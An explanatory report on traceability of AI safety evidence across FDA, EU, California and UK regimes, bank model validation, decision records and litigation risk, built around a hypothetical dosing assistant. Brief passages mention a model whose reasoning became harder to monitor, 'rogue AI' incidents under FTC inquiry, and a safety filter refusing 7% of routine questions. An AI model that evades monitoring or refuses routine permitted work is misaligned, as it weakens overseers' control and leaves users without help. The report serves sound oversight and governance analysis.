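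Manufacturers should also list the faults they know about but haven't fixed, and explain why each one is acceptable. This list is one of the most useful items in the submission, because a company can easily fill a file with passed tests. It works best for ordinary software faults. The dosing assistant's 15 wrong answers about patients with reduced kidney function don't come from a single faulty line of code, so the company would have to describe the pattern and what it did to contain it.

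In January 2025, the FDA published draft recommendations specific to AI for public comment, titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA asks manufacturers for test data that is independent of the training data, results for relevant subgroups, measures of uncertainty, and a description of how they will monitor performance after release. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, even in final form, but a company that ignores it can expect questions from the FDA.

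The American and European files have much the same contents but differ more in when an outsider reads them. An FDA reviewer can send questions back before release, and the manufacturer can't sell the device until the agency is satisfied. The provider of the European CV software might never receive such questions. However, the deficient FDA submissions mentioned in Rempel's thesis show that early review doesn't guarantee good traceability.

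### Evidence about general-purpose models

A regulator assessing a general-purpose model has no single intended use to start from. The AI Act therefore sets separate duties for these models, with stricter ones for models that pose *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how providers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

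Providers that sign the safety chapter have to write two main documents. A *Safety and Security Framework* describes how the provider assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. A *Model Report* applies that framework to one model, and the provider normally has to give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the provider must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include test results, descriptions of the mitigations and any reports by outside evaluators.

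The reasoning and its conditions resemble an assurance case, though the Code doesn't prescribe that format. The framework must also name who is responsible for the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A reviewer can then check whether the people who vouch for the process also run it.

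For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more, and it often should, because if the grader marked one answer in ten incorrectly, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples would contain a grading mistake. Even five samples show what kind of questions the testers asked, which a score alone does not show.

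Signing the Code has less legal effect than following a cited standard. Under the July amendment to the AI Act, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume that they comply. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes signing as creating a presumption of compliance, which the amendment contradicts.

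Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also restrict or withdraw a model. The evaluations matter most for judging evidence, because the AI Office can compare a provider's result with its own. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

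California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

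SB 53 doesn't give officials the right to test or approve a model before release. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, so a reader may learn that a company assessed the risk of a cyberattack and considered it acceptable, but not how many tests it ran. The law helps traceability mainly by committing the company to a public statement that investigators and whistleblowers can later compare with the internal record.

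Britain has an expert testing body, AISI, but no law of this kind. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Companies don't have to give AISI a model before release, or act if its assessment differs from their own. Martino Lena gives the recent example of Anthropic releasing its Mythos 5.1 model without giving AISI access beforehand. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators.

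A parliamentary committee identifies ten gaps in the British system. Four concern the evidence for a release: the state has no statutory access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, companies don't have to produce evidence of safety before release, and the government can't stop a release. Requiring evidence achieves little unless someone can check it and companies have to act on the result. The committee also recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but the government can reject its recommendations.

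| | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | Britain, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at release | Model Report to the AI Office, for companies that sign the safety chapter | Public summary of risk assessments, for large developers | Whatever the company chooses to share |
| Official tests of the model | The AI Office can require access | No power to require access | By agreement with the company |
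| Power to restrict a release | Yes | No | No |

### How a reviewer works through a file

A reviewer can rarely read everything. Suppose a reviewer from a notified body has a few days with the dosing assistant's file and its 40 risks. Four of the chains are broken, for example because a test used the wrong version. If the reviewer follows eight risks chosen at random, there is a 39% chance that all eight chains are intact. The reviewer would have to follow 21 to have at least a 95% chance of finding a broken one.

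It makes sense for a reviewer to trace every critical risk to its tests and mitigations, and to do the same for a random sample of the other risks. The reviewer should choose the sample on the day of the review, because a company that knows it in advance can tidy up the records for those risks and leave the others.

For the risk of an outdated dose, the reviewer first asks where the 24-hour limit came from. The reviewer then checks that the nightly program is running on the wards and that the fingerprint in the test record matches the version there. Next, the reviewer reads some of the test questions, looks for the test of the printed expiry date, and checks that the medical director signed after the results arrived. Any of these steps could reveal a missing document or a date in the wrong order.

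The reviewer also works backwards, preferably from something the company didn't select. For example, a nurse's complaint about old printouts should lead to a hazard, a requirement and a mitigation. If the complaint matches no hazard on the list, the list is incomplete, and the reviewer couldn't have discovered that by starting from the list. The reviewer can also start from a line in the change log. If an engineer changed the rule for matching guideline titles in May, the record should show which tests the team repeated.

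The test report gives only totals, so the reviewer asks for the raw results. If the report gives a total of 3,000 questions but the question numbers in the raw results go up to 3,140, someone has to explain the missing 140. They might be duplicates, the test might have crashed on them, or the testers might have removed them after seeing the answers.

The reviewer can also have a pharmacist regrade some of the answers. If the pharmacist rereads 300 answers that the automated grader marked as safe and finds no mistakes, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the answers marked safe could still contain an old dose. That is ten times the company's claimed limit of 0.1%, so regrading a small sample can reveal a grader that makes many mistakes but can't confirm the company's figure. Planting old doses among the answers tests the grader more efficiently.

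Finally, the reviewer can repeat a test. The company reported six wrong doses in 3,000 questions about adults without any of the excluded conditions, or 0.2%. If that rate is correct, 300 new questions would produce 0.6 wrong doses on average. Two or more would appear about 12% of the time, so two wrong doses would be no cause for alarm. Five or more would appear only about once in 2,500 repetitions, so the reviewer should suspect the original result if that happens. A small repeat like this can expose a badly wrong figure, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4%.

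Rerunning the company's own test questions shows whether it reported its results accurately and whether others can reproduce them. Using new questions also shows whether the result holds beyond the original set.

Under European law, a notified body can demand further evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. National authorities can obtain the documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can ask for source code only if it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient.

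The AI Office has similar powers over some AI systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Under the July amendment, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. Those explanations can help officials judge whether the company uses its traceability record. It probably does if an engineer can show within minutes why the guideline limit is 24 hours, but if three people give different reasons, the record may have been written for the inspection.

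### Whether there are enough reviewers

A review like this takes days of expert work for one product, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the reviewers weren't ready. Its amendment is meant to speed up the designation of notified bodies by letting those that already assess other products submit a single application.

It also gives existing notified bodies temporary authority to assess AI in the products they already cover. According to its introduction, this authority lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it will end in January 2028, before the duties for AI in those products begin in August 2028. Bodies that want to continue must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, and the number of reviewers available will then depend on how quickly the authorities process the applications.

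Designation will also depend on expertise. Applicants must use a new list of codes to show which technologies they can assess. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents fall under a separate code for emerging technologies. A body that knows how to assess software for reading X-rays must show separately that it can assess an agent that prescribes drugs. This protects the quality of reviews, but it may leave few bodies qualified to assess the newest systems.

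Under the amendment, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount is left to the EU's normal budget process. The Office can appoint outside experts and auditors to fill gaps. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government can't manage AI safety without assembling people with the right skills. Regulators are competing with the companies they regulate to hire those people.

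Private firms could do some of the assessment work. A British government study in 2024 counted 524 firms in the country that sold AI assurance services, 84 of which specialised in them. These figures don't show how good the firms' assessments are. Buyers have no widely accepted qualification to look for, and one firm's "AI audit" may be a review of policies while another's involves running thousands of tests.

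Independence is also a problem because the provider usually chooses and pays the assessor. A strict assessor may lose customers to a lenient one. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any with the right designation. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the July amendment instead has the Commission entrust the assessment to a notified body, while the provider pays. Separating the choice from the payment removes one incentive to be lenient, and other forms of assurance could use the same arrangement.

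The Code of Practice generally calls for outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk. A provider is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exemption is realistic while experts are scarce. It also means that a shortage of evaluators can reduce independent evidence just when a regulator has too few staff to collect its own.

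An outside assessor's report is most useful when it states the limits of the work. If an assessor had two days, could not see the raw results and tested a version of the system without the filter, the record should include those facts beside the conclusion.

### When the provider defines success

Even if a regulator can follow every link in a record, the provider may have passed a test it designed itself. Martino Lena argues that AI companies still decide much of what a safety claim depends on, including what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The Code of Practice requires providers to justify some of these decisions but lets them judge how much explanation is enough.

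One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests. In tests of whether the model could do dangerous tasks, OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming it could have done the tasks. This is cautious because it risks making the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of whether a model gives harmful answers, however, counting refusals as successes makes the model look safer. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which of these effects the rule had.

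In the same document, OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment. Better tests could measure the loss of monitoring, but deciding how much loss is acceptable is a judgement that no test or scoring rule could settle.

Stopping rules can have a larger effect than either. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. Testers have a 33% chance of seeing at least one success in 20 attempts, and a 98% chance in 200. A company that stops at 20 could truthfully report that its testers never got the model to do the task, and every link from the risk to that result would be correct.

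Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where such decisions are unavoidable. Each provider would have to state what it decided at each point and why. The regulator wouldn't dictate the answers, but it could see which companies had made unusual decisions and ask them to explain. In a traceability record, each decision would be a separate item linked to the test results it affects.

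The proposal would be fairly cheap and would make results easier to compare, but a company could disclose a bad decision without changing it. Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards too ambitious while the technology is changing so quickly. The British committee wants more than the proposal offers, and argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The first gap the committee identifies is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds.

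The two remedies suit different kinds of decision. How much risk of a catastrophe the public should bear is a political question, and a company has an interest in the answer. Whether to run 20 attempts or 200 is a technical question with a political consequence, and a fixed number could soon be out of date. A regulator could deal with many of the technical choices by requiring providers to report the result under each alternative. For the GPT-6 Astra tests, providers would report one score that counts refusals as successes and another that counts them as failures, along with the number of attempts at each task.

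## What executives need to approve or stop a system

The medical director who approves the dosing assistant has less time than a regulator's reviewer and must decide whether to release the system, release it with limits, delay it, or withdraw a version that doctors already use. The staff who prepare the evidence should present the facts that could change that decision, because a general statement that the tests went well doesn't help the director choose.

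Delay can also cause harm. Suppose doctors choose a wrong dose in 0.5% of cases without the assistant and in 0.2% with it. On wards with 200 questions a day, a 90-day delay would then lead to about 54 more wrong doses. In its risk framework, the American standards institute NIST asks organisations to consider workable alternatives that don't use AI, and the doctors' current practice is one of them.

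Approval also happens more than once. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to decide whether to proceed with developing, using or selling a model.

### The decision record

A decision record is a page or two that sets out what the company decided, on what evidence, and who answers for it. For version 2.3 of the dosing assistant, it might look like this:

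| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release with limits: four adult wards in one hospital, until 31 August |
| Largest residual risks | Wrong dose for an adult: six in 3,000 test questions, upper limit 0.4%. Outdated dose: none in 3,000, upper limit 0.1%, which still allows more than one serious injury in ten years, so a pharmacist confirms every dose of the most dangerous drugs |
| Evidence and its age | Both tests: April, version 2.3. Pharmacists' catch rate of 60%: February, version 2.2, so out of date |
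| Untested conditions | Photographed prescriptions (uploads switched off); nights with only one pharmacist on call |
| Open failures | The filter refuses 7% of routine questions, and the limit is 3% |
| Dissent | The hospital's chief pharmacist would wait for a new catch-rate study, because version 2.3 makes different mistakes |
| Who accepts each risk | The company's medical director: wrong and outdated doses. The hospital's medical director: delays caused by refusals |
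| What would reverse the decision | A serious injury from a recommended dose; four or more wrong doses in a weekly sample of 500 answers; a new language model |
| Who can stop the system at once | Any on-call pharmacist |

The record names a person for each risk because a committee can accept a risk without any member being able to explain why. It also includes the chief pharmacist's objection because the objection may turn out to be right. The company's medical director should answer the objection in writing, for instance by committing to limit the release to four wards and schedule the new study for June.

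"Untested conditions" should include anything the company has chosen not to measure or can't measure. NIST asks organisations to document both.

The conditions for reversing the decision need as much care as the pass marks in a test. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.2%, a weekly sample of 500 answers will contain one wrong dose on average. It will contain four or more, enough to trigger the stopping rule, in only about 2% of weeks. Over 13 weeks, that gives a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. If the failure rate rises to the company's limit of 1%, the rule has about a 74% chance of catching it in any one week. A stricter rule would catch the rise sooner but stop a good system more often. The executives should choose the rule before release, when nobody has to defend a system already in use.

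Executives should revisit a decision after some events, even if the system seems fine. Under the *Code of Practice*, a provider must update its justification if something has seriously undermined it, such as new tools, a change in how people use the model, better test methods, or incidents or near misses involving "the model or a similar model". A competitor's incident can therefore prompt a review, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic.

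The Code also requires providers to keep track of key decisions about risk, but lets them wait to compile the material until the AI Office asks for it. A record compiled two years after the release is weaker evidence, because its author knows how the release turned out. The company should date and sign the record before the system goes live.

### A dashboard that is 95% green

Executives usually see a summary before they see any record, and the summary can mislead them even if every line in it is correct.

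Suppose the assistant's safety dashboard has 20 lines, one for each group of risks. Nineteen are green and one is red, so a manager presents the system as "95% green". The red line covers dangerous drug combinations, which the assistant should warn doctors about. In testing, it gave no warning for 15 of 50. The team estimates that this failure would cause three serious injuries a year, and that the risks on the green lines would together cause 0.2. The red line therefore accounts for about 94% of the expected serious injuries.

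The problem gets worse at higher levels of the organisation. If the company has ten products in the same state, the board sees a company-wide average of 95%, which doesn't show the ten severe risks.

Leaving out untested risks also inflates the percentage of green groups. If the team has five more groups of risks that it hasn't tested, only 19 of 25 are green, or 76%. The colours don't show how strong the evidence is. Pregnancy would be green after just 40 tests without a failure if the rule were based only on the failure rate.

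Linking each line of the summary to its raw result guards against much of this. A director who opens the red line should see the requirement, the test run, the version tested and the 15 missing warnings. Without the link, the director couldn't tell whether red meant missing warnings or an overdue form. A director who opens the pregnancy line would see the 40 questions and could ask why it is green.

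Software can also use the links to set the colours. It can apply a fixed rule to the results and turn a line grey when the tested version no longer matches the one in use. If a manager overrides a colour, the dashboard should keep the original beside the new one, with the manager's name and reason.

Traceability works only if somebody opens the links. At each monthly meeting, a director could open the links for the most severe risk and for one green line chosen at random. If two of the 19 green lines rely on tests of the wrong version, checking a different line each month for a year gives an 88% chance of finding at least one.

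The most severe risks should come first, each on its own line, whatever their colour. Giving the whole system the colour of its worst line prevents a red line from being hidden, but with hundreds of lines the overall colour will nearly always be red, and executives will learn to ignore it.

### Who owns, challenges, audits and oversees

The person who proposes a release usually gains from it, so somebody else has to check the evidence. Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice* divides the work into four responsibilities. A provider that follows the arrangement in the middle column is presumed to have divided them properly. The right-hand column applies the same division to the dosing assistant, although the Code doesn't bind its maker.

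| Responsibility | Who holds it | Work on the dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | Proposes the release, fixes open failures, responds to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Has independent reviewers check the tests and adds their opinion to the decision record |
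| Assurance | The head of internal audit or a similar party, with outside help as appropriate | Checks whether the reviewers did their job and reports to the board |
| Oversight | A committee of the board or another independent body | Questions the largest risks and the dissent, and checks that the process works |

Internal audit should check how the reviewers worked rather than repeat their tests. For example, an auditor doesn't need to know anything about drug doses to find out whether the reviewers approved 30 test reports in one afternoon.

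Even with this separation, a chief risk officer may report to a chief executive who wants the release, which is why the assurance role reports to the board. The Code also doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto, so a company that wants one has to write it into its own rules and specify who may overrule it.

In small and medium-sized companies, a lighter arrangement is possible: one board member can hold the main responsibility for oversight, and the board can provide assurance by reviewing the process periodically. This is realistic for a company of 30 people, but one forceful founder could dominate several of the roles.

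Commitment 8 also covers resources and culture. The resources include computing power, which a reviewer needs to repeat a large test. Signs of a healthy culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report concerns to the authorities. A board could start by checking its own decision records for dissent. If there is none across 20 releases in a row, the evidence may have been unusually clear, or people may have stopped objecting.

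The European Commission's October 2026 report on the commitment focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it identifies as the part most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist. It covers the purpose of the rules as well as their wording. That could matter for a chief risk officer who runs no products but whose bonus depends on the launch date, because the appointment fits the wording about separate roles but undermines the reason for separating them.

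### How banks challenge their models

Banks have divided the work in a similar way for years, because a faulty credit risk model can cost them a lot of money. They call the independent check *validation*, and use the word more broadly than engineers do, to cover a model's design, reliability and limitations.

The main American text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other banking regulators issued jointly with it in April and which replaced guidance from 2011. It describes three parts of validation. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, they would work like this:

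- **Conceptual soundness.** The validators examine the design, the data and the assumptions, for example whether the model treats a missing salary as a salary of zero.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare predictions with events. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would default and 5% did, it may need adjusting.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still works when customers, products or the economy change.

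The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Standing is easy to overlook, but a junior reviewer may find the fault in the drug warnings and explain it clearly, yet still be unable to stop the release.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, the guidance recommends telling those involved about its limitations and adding controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The dosing company's release is similarly limited to four wards because the figure for the pharmacists' catch rate is out of date.

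American regulators give more weight to how rigorous a review is than to where the reviewers sit in the organisation, whereas the European Code relies heavily on reporting lines. An outsider can check reporting lines more easily than the quality of a review, but a separate department can still approve everything it receives. A company needs both a separate review department and some way to test its reviewers, such as planting errors in the material they review.

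The American guidance is also limited in force and scope. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers credit-scoring models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, such as a chatbot that discusses loans with customers, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems.

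Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. According to the National Law Review's summary, the fourth principle calls for ongoing, independent validation that provides effective challenge. In its slides for an October 2025 meeting on AI, the authority describes the principles as covering all types of model.

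That month, the authority discussed with 21 firms how to apply its principles to AI. At later meetings, firms said that the principles gave them enough room to innovate (Bank of England, 2026). Firms have an interest in flexible rules, so their approval doesn't show that the principles catch faulty models.

The banks' method only partly applies here. A lender learns within months or years which borrowers defaulted, so its validators can compare thousands of outcomes with the predictions. The dosing company may never learn which patients recovered slowly because of a slightly wrong dose, and validators can't wait for catastrophes to happen before judging a model that might cause them. For these risks, effective challenge has to focus on the tests and the reasoning.

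### What a management certificate covers

A supplier may offer an executive a certificate as a shortcut, most often for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. According to NIST's comparison of its own framework with the standard's final draft, the standard requires top management to demonstrate leadership, set an AI policy, assign roles and authority, and review how well the management system is working. The organisation must also carry out internal audits and assess its AI risks.

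These duties are useful because an executive who chairs the management review can find out that incident reports arrive late or that the test team has lost half its staff. But the review covers how the organisation works, and needn't include a decision about whether version 2.3 is safe enough for four wards.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties of the AI system. A management-system certificate comes from a process audit. It can show that a company has a procedure for stopping a bad release, but not that anyone would have used it to stop a particular release.

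Their own method combines the two. Assessors interview everyone from leaders to users, examine data and test results, and write a report modelled on business accounting reports. The researchers tried the method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that it works, but they tested only two systems. They don't claim to show that a good process causes good results, and they regard each as an incomplete sign of quality.

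An executive buying AI should ask the supplier which products and which parts of its organisation its certificate covers, then request the decision record and test results for the exact version on offer. If the supplier can produce only the certificate, the buyer knows little about the product.

### When records become evidence against the company

A candid decision record lists unresolved failures, dissent and the name of the person who accepted the risk. A regulator or an injured patient's lawyer would find all three useful as evidence.

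American AI companies faced this problem in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an investigation that summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but gave no details.

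*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would engage constructively. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. An investigation isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

The FTC may have requested marketing materials alongside incident records to check for misleading claims. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the agency can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Brinsa is a consultant, and the FTC hasn't disclosed what kind of case it is considering. If the dosing company's brochure promises that the assistant "never" quotes an outdated dose, its test record doesn't support the claim,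 because the tests only put an upper limit of 0.1% on how often that happens. The company should link each safety claim in its marketing to a result it had before publishing the claim.

Regulators' inquiries can also extend to outside evaluators. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the FTC's inquiry includes METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. If a company keeps vague notes, investigators may therefore find more detail in its evaluator's notes.

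Some lawyers advise companies to put less in writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes legal guidance that warns against documents such as an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault, because an opposing lawyer could use it to sway a jury. The paper argues that companies have a perverse incentive to suppress such records if the law doesn't require them to document dangers.

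The fear has some basis. *Pitfalls* cites Grimshaw v. Ford, a California case about the Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank could leak in a rear-end collision. After such a collision killed one person and badly burned another, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. The test results hurt Ford mainly because they showed that the company knew of the danger and sold the car without fixing it. A record of the same tests followed by a redesign would have helped its defence.

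*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers, drawing on evidence from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Much of that evidence comes from heavily regulated fields, where competitors also have to keep records, so it is less informative about a company that writes down its doubts while its rivals don't.

There are three main proposals for reducing the conflict:

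- **Legal privilege.** IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* discusses using the confidentiality of legal advice to protect records of attacks that testers try on a system. This may encourage franker testing, but privilege protects communications with lawyers and not the underlying facts. A company that shows the record to a regulator as evidence may also lose the protection.
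- **Safe harbours.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Serious violations and bad faith can be excluded. This rewards the right behaviour, but it needs a legislature or regulator to create it.
- **A duty to document.** If every developer has to record dangers, silence no longer gives any of them an advantage. *Pitfalls* favours this approach, and warns that voluntary transparency lets companies publish only what makes them look good.

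A duty to document most directly counters the incentive to avoid written warnings, provided somebody inspects the records. Until such a duty applies, an executive who discourages those warnings makes a mistake. AI systems produce logs automatically, so much of the evidence of a failure will exist whether or not anyone writes a memo, but without the memo the company loses evidence that it noticed the problem and responded.

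The dosing company can reduce its exposure by recording failures as facts, such as "The assistant gave no warning for 15 of 50 dangerous combinations." Beside each failure, the record should show who dealt with it, what they changed and when they repeated the test. A statement like "This thing will kill someone" is alarming and gives an engineer nothing to fix.
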